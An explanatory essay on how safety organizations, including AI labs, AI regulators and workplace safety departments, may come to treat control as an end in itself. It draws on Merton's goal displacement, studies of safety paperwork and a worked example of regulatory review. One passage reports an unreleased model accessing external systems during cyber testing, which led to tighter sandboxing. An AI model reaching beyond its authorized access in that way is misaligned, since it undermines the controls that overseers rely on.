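# How safety organizations come to treat control as the end rather than the means

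## Safety organizations and the kinds of control they hold

A safety organization is an organization, or a department inside one, whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. The mission of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to its *What We Do*, is to protect public health, partly by ensuring that drugs and medical devices are safe and effective. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. A factory's safety department inspects the machines, trains new workers, investigates accidents and can usually stop a job that looks dangerous. An AI lab's safety team tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network, then designs safeguards and advises the people who decide on release.

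Each of these organizations holds some control, meaning the power to decide what a machine, a person or an organization may do. They probably could not do their work without it. A drug regulator that could only give advice could not stop a company from selling a medicine that the regulator believed was harmful. But control also has drawbacks, such as patients waiting longer for a drug or a production line standing idle. People accept these drawbacks because the control prevents harm, so whenever an organization defends or extends its control, it remains an open question whether doing so still serves that purpose.

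### The labs and the public bodies

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Google DeepMind, which combines two older research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation.

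Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all say that they work for everyone. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the legal scholar Lévesque (2026), compares their statements. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity in its charter, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity".

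These sentences name an outcome and leave the means almost entirely open. None of them mentions control or uses the word "safe." The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim criticized OpenAI's omission of safety, telling Fortune (2026) that without an explicit reference to it, it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for it. OpenAI says its wording and approach changed to serve the same goal. A drug regulator that wants to know whether a refusal prevented harm can at least look at what the drug did in countries that allowed it. Even with better wording, a lab would have no comparable way to find out whether delaying a model left humanity better off.

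Among public bodies, the EU AI Office has the most legal power. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, against companies that supply general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, is a research body, not a regulator. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce them.

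The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a centre for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre tests models for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is a trade purpose rather than a safety one. The FDA's mission similarly includes helping to speed up medical innovation. So even a public body may have more than one outcome to serve, and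 anyone who asks whether its control still serves its intended outcome has to say which outcome they mean.

### Four objects of control

The harm that a safety organization is trying to prevent may come from a machine, someone else's conduct, the organization's own mistakes, or the loss of its ability to act at all. Each source of harm calls for control over something different.

Control over AI systems is the most direct. Labs can limit which networks a model can reach, restrict its permissions, run it in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), or stop training it. These controls are meant to prevent a system from acting outside what people have authorized or helping somebody do damage. Events in 2026 gave some support to these concerns. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed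 external systems during internal cyber testing. The company responded in August by tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Because the model was unreleased, only control over the system itself could have caught the problem, not rules about customers or sales.

A lab that keeps its own models under control can still do nothing about a careless competitor, and this is the usual reason for seeking control over other actors through licences, access or law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the economics behind this reason. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for the damage it does. Economists call such damage an externality, and Anthropic expects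 AI to produce unusually large ones.

The AI Act is the clearest example of legal control over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Providers of the most advanced models have extra obligations to address large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these harms, among them chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI.

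The American centre has much less control over developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before release. Such agreements let the government examine a model early enough to make a difference, but developers can decline to take part. Labs also hold control over other actors, though no law gave it to them. When a lab decides which customers may use a powerful model, and for what, it is running a small licensing system.

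The third object of control is internal procedure, which sets who must sign what, which tests come first, and what result stops a launch. It is meant to prevent a known danger from getting through because the deadline was close or because checking was nobody's job. Many factories require a written permit before anyone enters a tank or works on live wiring, because experienced people in a hurry skip steps. The equivalent at a lab is its safety framework, the published rules on which dangers require safeguards, and which ones, and which dangers require a halt. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European legal requirements.

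The case for such rules is that people who commit to them in advance will find it harder to justify abandoning them when a launch is at stake. How hard depends on who makes the final decision. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative decides. A Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit has the authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

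Control over the organization's own position, meaning its funds, votes and leadership, is the least obvious of the four kinds. It prevents no accident directly, but the argument for it is that a safety organization that loses its money or independence will soon lose the other three kinds of control as well. Anthropic makes this argument about itself. In an ordinary American company, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. The law on public benefit corporations permits directors to weigh the public interest as well, but gives the public no way to make them do so. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed for five people with no financial stake in the company, with the power to appoint a share of the directors that would grow to a majority. Anthropic expects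 the trust to matter mostly in extreme cases, such as ensuring that leaders check future models for catastrophic risks when there is pressure to be first to market.

A group can hold this kind of control without owning most of a company's shares. When the 2025 restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the shares in the OpenAI company, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 percent, but special voting rights allow the Foundation alone to appoint and replace every director. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so its wealth depends heavily on how the company does. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the founders keep 50.1 percent of the voting power on general shareholder matters, as Stokel-Walker reports from the company's prospectus. The trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

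The American testing centre has very little control over its own position. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lasted days in April 2026, the next a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the centre's findings could now be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money and attention. Either way, the centre's ability to do its job depends on people it does not control, a situation Anthropic built its trust to avoid.

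### Means and ends

Philosophers distinguish instrumental goals, which people want for what they bring about, from terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. When parents tell their fifteen-year-old daughter to be home by ten, their terminal goal is her safety, and the curfew is instrumental. If they learned that it made her less safe, say because she had begun taking a dark short cut to get back in time, they would change it. If she still has to be in by ten when she is thirty and living with them for a few months between flats, one explanation is that her parents have come to want the curfew for its own sake. Sociologists call the corresponding change in an organization goal displacement.

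But that is only one explanation. The parents may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the neighbourhood has become dangerous. Or they may have rented the spare room to a lodger who complains about noise after ten, in which case the curfew serves a purpose other than the one they mention. The rule is the same in each case, so nobody could tell the reason for it by reading it.

In organizations, means tend to form chains, which makes this harder. Anthropic, for example, argues that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. Revenue is therefore a means to building models, which are a means to doing research, which is a means to benefiting humanity. Each link could be sound, but the people who work on the first may go for years without having to ask about the last. If a middle link failed, for instance because most of the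 useful research could be done on smaller models, revenue would look as healthy as before.

### Three competing answers for AI

One view is that control has become an end in itself for AI labs, and perhaps for the bodies that regulate them. On this view, people sought power over machines, competitors, procedures and boards to prevent a disaster, and their organizations now defend that power even where it no longer makes a disaster less likely. This can happen without hypocrisy, because leaders who sincerely believe that safety means keeping themselves in control will see any threat to their control as a threat to safety.

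Lévesque argues instead that money has become the end. In her account, all the leading AI companies started from the idea that AI's effects on society are too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, yet all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". She attributes this to the enormous amounts of capital needed to train and run AI systems. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period. If she is right, control is still a means, but the end is profit. We would then expect a lab to give up control for enough money, an offer that a lab seeking control for its own sake would refuse.

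The remaining answer is that control is still needed for safety, and that what looks like an attachment to power is a reasonable response to danger. OpenAI gives roughly this answer when it calls for international approaches to "preserving human control" and to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that slows progress in its own field. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". If this answer is true of an organization, it should be willing to give up a power once the danger has passed, or once someone else can use that power at least as well.

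More than one of these answers can be true. One may fit how a lab treats its models and another how it treats its shareholders, and a single fact will often fit all of them. Anthropic's founders may have kept 50.1 percent of the votes to stop new investors from pushing out directors who want to hold back a dangerous model. They could equally have kept them to stay in charge whatever happens to the mission, or to protect a very valuable business from interference by people who understand it less well.

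## What goal displacement is and how to recognize it

Since the same decision can fit several motives, a usable definition of goal displacement has to look at what an organization does with a means that has stopped working. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The organization adopted the means for a stated purpose.
2. The means and the purpose now conflict, so that changing or dropping the means would serve the purpose better than keeping it.
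3. The organization keeps the means, although it could know about the conflict.

Suppose a river town sets up a ferry office to prevent drownings, and the office requires a forty-minute inspection of every ferry each morning. The first ferry now leaves too late for people who start work at seven, so they row themselves across, and more of them drown than ever drowned from the ferries. The police record every drowning, and the office could read the records in an afternoon. If it keeps the forty-minute inspection anyway, it meets all three conditions.

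The test should be whether the office could know that it is no longer serving its original goal. Requiring actual knowledge would exclude most published cases, since *Doelverschuiving binnen toezichthoudende organisaties* (Huizinga and De Bree, 2017), a Dutch review of goal displacement in regulators, reports that staff and managers in most of them were convinced they were still working towards that goal. It would also let an organization escape the charge by never checking. The review describes the psychologist Tom Tyler's account of why American authorities still rely so heavily on deterrence despite growing evidence that it backfires. Deterrence suits hierarchical organizations and gets results in the short run, but Tyler also points to a lack of motivation to compare it with other approaches and a psychological barrier to noticing the damage. Huizinga and De Bree treat the last two as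 marks of displacement. How much checking to expect of an office is a matter of judgement, but an afternoon with the police records is clearly reasonable.

Other definitions are wider. A dictionary entry, *goals-displacement*, covers any case in which an organization replaces its original goals with others. Huizinga and De Bree count any gap between an organization's official goal and the one it pursues, including pursuing only part of the official goal or adding others to it. The three conditions cover only the narrower case that interested the sociologist Robert Merton, in which a means becomes an end.

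Safety can itself be a means that people come to treat as the goal. Huizinga and De Bree describe research on a day-care centre that was supposed to slow its clients' dementia and offer them meaningful, stimulating activities. The staff needed order and safety before they could do either, but in practice order and safety became their goals and they lost sight of the original ones. They saw their clients every day, so they could probably have noticed this.

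### Changes that look similar

The ferry office could change in other ways that outsiders might mistake for displacement. Suppose a bridge opens, the ferries stop running, and the office announces that it will now teach children to swim. This is goal succession, because the office openly takes up a new purpose after the old one has gone, and doesn't claim that swimming lessons make ferries safer. The American charity March of Dimes also went through goal succession when it turned from polio to birth defects.

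If the inspectors instead take on well-paid work certifying yachts, and after a few years spend most of their week at the marina, the office has drifted from its mission. Mission drift describes where an organization's activities have gone, whether because of displacement, money or a change of staff. In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao define it as a break, perceived from outside, between what an organization does and what people take it to be. In one of their examples, the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus accused several microfinance organizations, which lend small sums to poor people, of drifting towards profit. They also argue that drift can help an organization adapt when its surroundings change. Displacement, by contrast, always harms the purpose to some degree, because the means and the purpose conflict.

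In capture and corruption, somebody gains. The office is captured if the largest ferry company persuades it to require a type of hull that only that company owns, which drives out a cheaper rival. An inspector is corrupt if he takes €50 to sign the form without boarding the boat. A captured or corrupt office can meet all three conditions, because they show only that the stated purpose no longer governs the means, not what has replaced it. So even when all three are met, it still matters who benefits. If ending the bribes or the company's influence would fix the inspections, the problem is not displacement. Nor is it displacement when a lab keeps a control because the control is profitable.

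An office that makes an honest error does not meet the third condition. For example, if bodies wash up miles downstream and nobody can tell which kind of boat the victims fell from, the office cannot learn what effect its inspections have had. A reasoned change of priorities is not goal displacement either. After a flood, the office might cut inspections to ten minutes, move its staff to the flood barriers, and publish its estimate of how many lives each choice would save. Others can then check its reason for doing less of its old work. Huizinga and De Bree likewise exclude a regulator that gives some areas less attention because of a deliberate policy choice, such as one based on a risk analysis.

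Goal displacement is most closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. Suppose the town ties the office's budget to the number of defects it finds. The inspectors start writing up blown light bulbs, the count doubles, and it no longer shows whether the ferries are safe. If the town notices and drops the target the next spring, the measure has failed but no goal has been displaced. The count has become an end in itself if the town keeps paying for defects after ten years of reading about light bulbs.

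### Why purposes that are hard to measure invite displacement

*Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) gave the explanation that later writers have built on. According to Huizinga and De Bree, it defined displacement as the neglect of goals in favour of means that become goals, and later literature has mainly blamed abstract and complex goals, where progress is hard to see. An office that wants fewer drownings can count them, but an office that wants "confidence in river transport" can count only inspections, not confidence. Its staff would still need daily tasks and its managers would still need something to report, so both would turn to the inspections. The inspection figures could then remain good even if inspections stopped adding to confidence.

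Bohte and Meier (2000) studied this pattern in Texas public schools in *Goal displacement*. An agency's contribution to society is hard to judge, so evaluators often look at outputs such as inspections or solved cases, which gives staff an incentive to maximize those outputs. In Texas the output was the pass rate on standardized exams. Some school districts raised theirs by liberally exempting certain students from the exams, which did not improve anyone's education. Bohte and Meier found that this cheating was more common where resources were scarce and demands were extreme, so the cause was probably less that officials were unusually dishonest than that they could not get good results honestly.

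Goal displacement also happens in businesses. The University of Kansas's *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees into deceptive practices* (2017) describes a company whose senior managers cared so much about a unit's performance numbers that middle managers pushed their staff into unethical ways of producing them. Many employees raised concerns, but most went along. Senior managers could have found out, but they never checked whether people were doing the work that the numbers were supposed to reflect.

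For some mistakes, though, a business gets a signal that other organizations lack. DKT International's *Charities Need a Bottom Line Too* (2025) points out that a company that makes a big mistake has to face it or go broke, while a nonprofit may carry on for decades, persuading donors that it is doing its best. If donors keep paying for schoolrooms in Peru, the charity will keep building them whether or not they are needed. A frontier lab gets this signal about its products, since customers can leave, but not about its safety work, because a model that makes the world more dangerous can still sell well.

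People may not even agree on what to measure. In 1987 the management scholars Rosabeth Moss Kanter and David Summers, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, observed that clients, professionals and donors may each judge the same service by a different standard. Huizinga and De Bree describe a further difficulty for regulators, whose purpose is to protect something abstract, such as a safe environment, by getting companies to change their behaviour permanently. Inspectors see little of that behaviour on occasional visits, but they do see violations. Those that are easy to find and process, such as missing paperwork, can crowd out more serious ones.

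It is unclear how often goal displacement occurs in regulatory agencies. Huizinga and de Bree (2021), in *Exploring the Risk of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies*, conclude that it may be much more common than people assume, because enforcement agencies have no sound tradition of evaluating their effects afterwards. But the lack of evaluations also makes this hard to confirm. *Indications of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies* gathers reports from enforcement professionals in a range of fields. The types they considered most damaging included a narrowing of goals after a calamity, and diversion through constant reorganization or strict output targets. These professionals know their agencies well, but their reports are impressions, and they could have mistaken a sensible change of priorities for displacement.

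### A worked example

Suppose a regulator reviews 100 AI systems, some of them harmful. Stopping a harmful system earns 50 points, and delaying a harmless one loses 4. The regulator can choose light review, which stops 60 percent of the harmful systems and delays 10 percent of the harmless ones, or strict review, which stops 90 percent of the harmful systems but delays half of the harmless ones.

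If 10 of the 100 systems are harmful, strict review stops 9 of them, worth 450 points, and delays 45 harmless ones at a cost of 180, which leaves 270. Light review stops 6, worth 300, and delays 9 at a cost of 36, which leaves 264. Strict review wins narrowly. The same sums for other numbers of harmful systems give:

| Harmful systems out of 100 | Light review | Strict review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
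| 2 | 20.8 | −106 | Light |
| 10 | 264 | 270 | Strict |
| 30 | 872 | 1,210 | Strict |

If *h* of the 100 systems are harmful, strict review stops 0.3*h* more of them than light review does, which gains 15*h* points. It also delays 0.4 × (100 − *h*) more harmless systems, which loses 1.6 × (100 − *h*) points. The two kinds of review break even when *h* is about 9.6.

The same strict review is right when 30 systems are harmful and does more damage than good when only 2 are. Somebody who knew only how strict the regulator was therefore couldn't tell whether its control had become an end. We also need to know whether the regulator loosens its review when harmful systems become rare and tightens it when they become common.

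A regulator that tightens after every scare and never loosens may be attached to its control. If it instead loosens whenever companies complain and never tightens, it may be captured, or it may have become attached to light review, since a lenient method can become an end as easily as a strict one. The test can also show that the regulator should stop reviewing altogether. With a single harmful system among the 100, for example, even light review scores −9.6. Huizinga and De Bree note that a regulator's goal is in principle finite, because it is reached once the companies have changed their behaviour for good.

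Regulators do not always respond in this way. Huizinga and De Bree cite the legal scholar Neil Gunningham, who examined policy documents from environmental regulators in the United States, Australia, England and the Netherlands. Many of these regulators believed one enforcement strategy suited every company, although research suggested that each strategy worked on only some companies. According to the review, a strong preference for one strategy is not displacement in itself but can lead to it.

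A regulator can also fail to adjust because it cannot tell that conditions have changed. In the example, strict review holds back 54 systems when 10 are harmful (9 harmful and 45 harmless) and about 51 when 2 are. A regulator that tracked only that total would barely notice that the number of harmful systems had fallen by four fifths. Oded, another scholar whose work the Dutch review discusses, describes two forms of this problem. In one, companies comply better overall, but the regulator still finds too many violations in the cases it checks and stays strict. In the other, compliance gets worse, but the regulator finds no more violations than before and stays lenient. Whether either regulator has displaced its goal or made an honest error depends on how easily it could have found out more.

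A short delay in relaxing strict review is weak evidence of goal displacement. If the number of harmful systems fell from 10 to 9, strict review would score 223 and light review 233.6, and a sensible regulator might well decide that the difference did not justify rewriting its rules. If the number fell to 2, strict review would score 126.8 points less than light review, and keeping it would be much harder to excuse.

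The test also works only when an organization has had reason to loosen its control. If a danger has only grown, an organization that has only tightened its control has done what its purpose required, and nobody has learned whether it would loosen that control if the danger shrank. This limits the test for frontier AI, where models have become more capable every year. Observers can still apply it to smaller controls, such as a restriction that a lab adopted against a particular danger that later testing ruled out.

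### When persistence may be prudence

Now suppose the numbers are in dispute. Critics say there are only 2 harmful systems and demand light review, while the regulator wants to stay strict. The regulator might reply that 50 points is far too low a value for stopping a harmful system, because some of the harm could never be undone. At 300 points, strict review scores higher even with 2 harmful systems, by 344 to 320.8. Anyone who sets the value above about 261 should agree with the regulator. The regulator might also dispute the count, because a harmful system that it held back never did any damage. The lack of damage is equally consistent with the review working and with there being little to stop.

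The risk of irreversible harm also makes it dangerous to experiment with looser rules. A regulator can normally loosen a rule for a year, see what happens, and tighten it again if necessary. But if a released model could help someone start an epidemic, tightening the rule afterward may be too late. Keeping the rule may then be prudent, though from outside it can look exactly like goal displacement.

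One way to tell them apart is to look at when the regulator chose its figures. If it valued a stopped system at 300 points from the beginning, its strictness follows from a judgement it made before it knew which review that value would favour. If it used 50 for years and switched to 300 a month after the number of harmful systems fell, it may have chosen the new figure to justify the control. It could also have learned something new that month, in which case it should be able to say what.

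It also helps to check whether the regulator tries to find out more, since one that stays strict because it is uncertain has every reason to reduce that uncertainty. It could study the systems it has held back in a sandbox, or follow what happened to them in countries that allowed them. Finding 2 harmful systems among those it held would support a very different conclusion from finding 9. Such work costs money, so a poor agency may do little of it only because it is short of staff, which isn't evidence of either prudence or goal displacement.

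A better test is to offer the regulator a choice that does not depend on the disputed figures. Suppose a new review stops 90 percent of harmful systems, as strict review does, but delays only 20 percent of the harmless ones. The new review is better whether the regulator values stopping a harmful system at 50 points or 300, and whether 2 systems are harmful or 30. A prudent regulator might doubt the 90 percent figure and ask to run the new review alongside the old one for a year, which would expose nobody to extra danger. If the regulator refuses even that trial when someone else would pay for it, prudence no longer explains why it keeps the old review.

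## How rules and safety paperwork become ends in bureaucracies

Even honest officials who are good at their jobs can come to value a rule for its own sake. In a 1940 essay included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton argues that being good at the job is part of the cause. Max Weber, the German sociologist who gave the classic account of bureaucracy, had emphasized its precision, reliability and efficiency. Merton accepted that description and asked what the same arrangements make an office do badly.

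### Merton's four steps

His argument runs as follows:

1. A bureaucracy works well only if its officials behave reliably, so it needs them to be strictly devoted to its rules.
2. Devoted officials come to treat the rules as absolute and stop thinking of them as serving a purpose.
3. They then adapt badly to cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The habits that make the office efficient in general therefore make it fail in particular cases.

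The second step needs the most explanation, because people can follow a rule strictly without forgetting what it is for. Merton compares discipline to the strength of a bridge. An engineer who expects loads of 20 tonnes might design for 30. Organizations likewise instil more devotion than the work requires, so that officials remain reliable under pressure. The extra strength does not harm the bridge, but Merton thought that strong feelings about discipline shift from the organization's aims to the details of its rules, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

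He also uses the economist Thorstein Veblen's term "trained incapacity" for a skill that becomes a blind spot when conditions change. Chickens that have learned to come for food at the sound of a bell will also come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them, because nothing in their training helps them notice that the bell now means something else.

### The case of Bernt Balchen

Merton's main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. He then went to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, sailing on a ship that flew the American flag and staying at Little America, in a region to which the United States had a claim. The naturalization bureau nevertheless held that he had been out of the country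 and could not receive his citizenship papers. It explained that treating Little America as American soil would mean ruling on an international question over which it had no authority.

The residence rule was presumably meant to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and Balchen had shown plenty, so his case illustrates Merton's third and fourth steps well. It is much weaker evidence for the second. Officials who thought the result absurd might have made the same decision, because a clerk who could declare part of Antarctica American would be making foreign policy. It would help to know whether the bureau also resisted counting time on American expeditions toward the requirement, which would have avoided the territorial question. Merton doesn't discuss this, and his source is a 1931 Chicago Tribune report that he quotes from someone else's book.

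One bad result also doesn't show that the office should drop the rule. Suppose the office follows the rule and decides 995 of 1,000 applications correctly. If clerks instead judged each applicant's attachment for themselves, they might get the other 5 right but 40 of the 995 wrong, so keeping the rule would be sensible. The office would seem to value the rule for its own sake if it also refused to let a senior official hear appeals, which could correct the 5 errors without changing the other 995 decisions.

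### Careers, loyalty and sacred rules

Merton thought that the way officials are paid and promoted strengthens their devotion to the rules. They can expect promotion by seniority, regular raises and a pension. An official with thirty years of service has a lot to lose by making an irregular decision, and probably little to gain even if it helps someone. Merton argued that these incentives, meant to secure discipline, also make officials timid and overly concerned with the letter of the regulations.

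Promotion by seniority also gives colleagues little reason to compete, so they tend to be loyal to one another. That loyalty helps the office run smoothly, but officials may also use it against the public or their elected superiors. Merton cites A. L. Lowell's book on English government, which describes how officials who felt slighted by a new minister could withhold details so that he made mistakes and took the blame. If he tried to dominate them, they could bring him more documents than he had time to sign, let alone read.

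Merton thought officials' pride in their craft might matter more than self-interest in explaining such behaviour, because it leads people to resist changes that others impose on them. He accepted that officials defend their advantages, but considered self-interest "too facile and partly erroneous" as an explanation. He saw the same pride even in pickpockets, who enjoy mastering the theft of a wallet from the left front trouser pocket despite the extra risk. If he was right, an organization could guarantee everyone's job and salary during a reform and still meet resistance.

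Pride can also give a rule moral standing, a process Merton calls sanctification. Suppose a hospital requires two signatures to take drugs from its store because a clerk once stole some. Years later it installs a cabinet that counts every pill, and a manager proposes requiring only one signature. A pharmacist might object that the cabinet cannot detect a swapped pill, which still defends the second signature as a means of preventing theft. But if the objection is that no decent pharmacy would work that way, the pharmacist may have come to value the second signature for its own sake.

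### Evidence and conjecture in Merton's account

The essay gives examples but no systematic data. Balchen's case and Lowell's stories are evidence that officials sometimes apply rules rigidly and defend their position. Merton also quotes unemployed men who complained that clerks at a Greenwich employment exchange were harsh, but he adds in a footnote that the researcher who recorded the complaints saw rushed clerks and little sign of harshness.

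Merton's explanation for the rigidity is conjecture. He offers no measurements to show that organizations instil more devotion than they need, that this devotion shifts from aims to rules, or that graded careers encourage the shift. He was fairly open about this. He left questions for later research, including whether promotion by seniority improves efficiency and how bureaucracies come to attach emotion to their codes, the step his whole argument depends on. Officials might also be rigid because they have no authority to make exceptions, or because they fear blame. Separating these explanations requires watching people at work and asking what they think of the rules they follow, as researchers have done with safety staff and construction crews.

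### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work from the safety of work. Organizations often treat the two as the same thing. Safety work is activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. A scaffolder who secures every joint because he takes care over his work improves the safety of work without doing safety work. A manager who tabulates last month's injuries is doing safety work, which may or may not prevent future injuries.

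Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds:

- Social safety work affirms that people value safety. Some companies, for example, open meetings with a "safety moment", in which somebody says a few words about it.
- Demonstrated safety work proves to outsiders, such as inspectors or clients, that the organization is safe.
- Administrative safety work sets up rules and requirements and follows them.
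- Physical safety work changes the work environment, for instance by putting a guard on a saw.

A critical blog post, *smoke screen safety*, objects that safety means helping people tackle risk, not any of these four things. The objection has some force, since a useful talk between a supervisor and a nervous apprentice doesn't clearly fit any of them. But the scheme does let people ask how an activity is supposed to prevent an injury.

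The link between physical safety work and preventing injuries is usually short. Other kinds of safety work depend on longer chains of cause and effect, as Provan and Rae (2020) told a forum of Australian inspectors in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* An induction course prevents an injury only if it changes what workers know and that knowledge changes what they do. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product, which could protect people only if workers read it.

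Rae and Provan argue that organizations offer evidence of safety work in place of evidence that people are safe, which is extremely hard to produce. They conclude that safety work is mainly a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. Safety work can be a performance without being a case of goal displacement. If a builder fills in safety forms because clients would otherwise refuse to hire him, the forms succeed in getting him work, even though that isn't their stated purpose. It would be goal displacement if he kept filling them in after clients had stopped asking, though he could see that the time they took was making the site more dangerous.

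### What safety professionals do all day

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, looked for the purpose behind individual tasks. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals monthly for six months, and an embedded researcher observed work in the field for more than 240 hours. They then sorted their findings into the four kinds of safety work.

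The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They often could not state the purpose of a task, and the researchers reported an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers. In *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, an interview for Safety Labs by Slice, Provan recalled a senior participant who thought the most valuable part of the job was about twenty conversations a week, which passed information between departments and caught problems early. The organization could not see those conversations, but it noticed when a report was a day late.

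The study covered only twelve people, too few to represent a profession, and used categories that two of its researchers had devised. It also did not show that the neglected physical work would have prevented injuries. Still, it is better evidence of lost purposes than a newspaper story about one naturalization decision, because it found people who struggled to name the objective of a task while they were doing it.

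They may have behaved this way more because they lacked power than because they were devoted to rules. The study found that they had difficulty doing physical safety work within the organization, and that line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Provan said in the interview that safety professionals rarely have a say in how a company designs a work site or how many people it puts on a shift. A department that cannot add a second person to the night shift, but can add a form about working alone, will probably add the form. If so, its control over procedure has grown because it can change so little about the work itself.

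Merton also expected that people inside a bureaucracy would seldom fully see what was wrong with its rules. Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review, describes research that suggests a more mixed view. Safety professionals in the Australian energy sector believed that safety bureaucracy was important but could also distract from operational safety. The review reports separate research in which regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance, and safety staff then focused on doing so. People under such pressure can keep up paperwork that they privately doubt.

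### Whether the paperwork prevents injuries

*Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) reports a trial of a common safety form on an Australian construction project. The form, called a "Take 5", is a card on which workers list hazards and precautions before they start a task. The project's managers first enforced the cards, then made them optional, then banned them, and then made them optional again, while researchers watched how people worked. Before the trial, about 80 workers had handed in roughly 100 cards a month. During the enforced period they completed about 101 a day. If each card took five minutes, as its name suggests, the cards would have taken more than eight hours of labour a day.

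The researchers found no difference between the periods in how much attention workers paid to hazards, equipment or one another. They never saw a worker change a plan in response to a card, but they did see workers change plans after looking at the site or hearing a comment from a colleague. Most workers filled in their cards before they reached the site, sometimes several at once, and one worker joked about doing a card blind. Cards with future dates lay around the canteen.

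Provan and Rae describe the same habit on other sites, where an apprentice fills in the card in the truck while the rest of the team sets up the job. Once an organization requires a written assessment, they say, completing the form becomes the task.

These workers did not revere the card in the way Merton's theory might suggest. When the researchers asked, none said it was making them safer at that moment. Many thought it could help others, such as beginners or crews with riskier jobs. But crews with riskier jobs did not find it helpful either, and experienced workers said they had learned from mentors. A rule can survive when almost everyone thinks it is useful for other people. Workers also saw the card as protection against blame. One crew kept filling it in during the ban because the job ahead was risky and new to them.

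The trial covered one project, did not measure injuries, and could not rule out a very small effect or a slow effect on what beginners learn. But it lasted only about six months, so a large company that relies on the cards could run its own trial. A company that kept using the cards before anyone had tested them might have been making an honest error, but that excuse is harder to accept now.

California requires employers to have a written injury prevention program, and also to look for hazards, fix them, investigate injuries and train workers. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, compared injury rates before and after inspections. In about a fifth of inspections, Insurance Journal (2012) reports, inspectors cited firms only for lacking the written program, a violation that carried a $150 fine. When inspectors instead cited specific failures, such as untrained workers or missing hazard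 surveys, injuries fell by about 20 percent, or roughly one a year in a workplace of 100 people.

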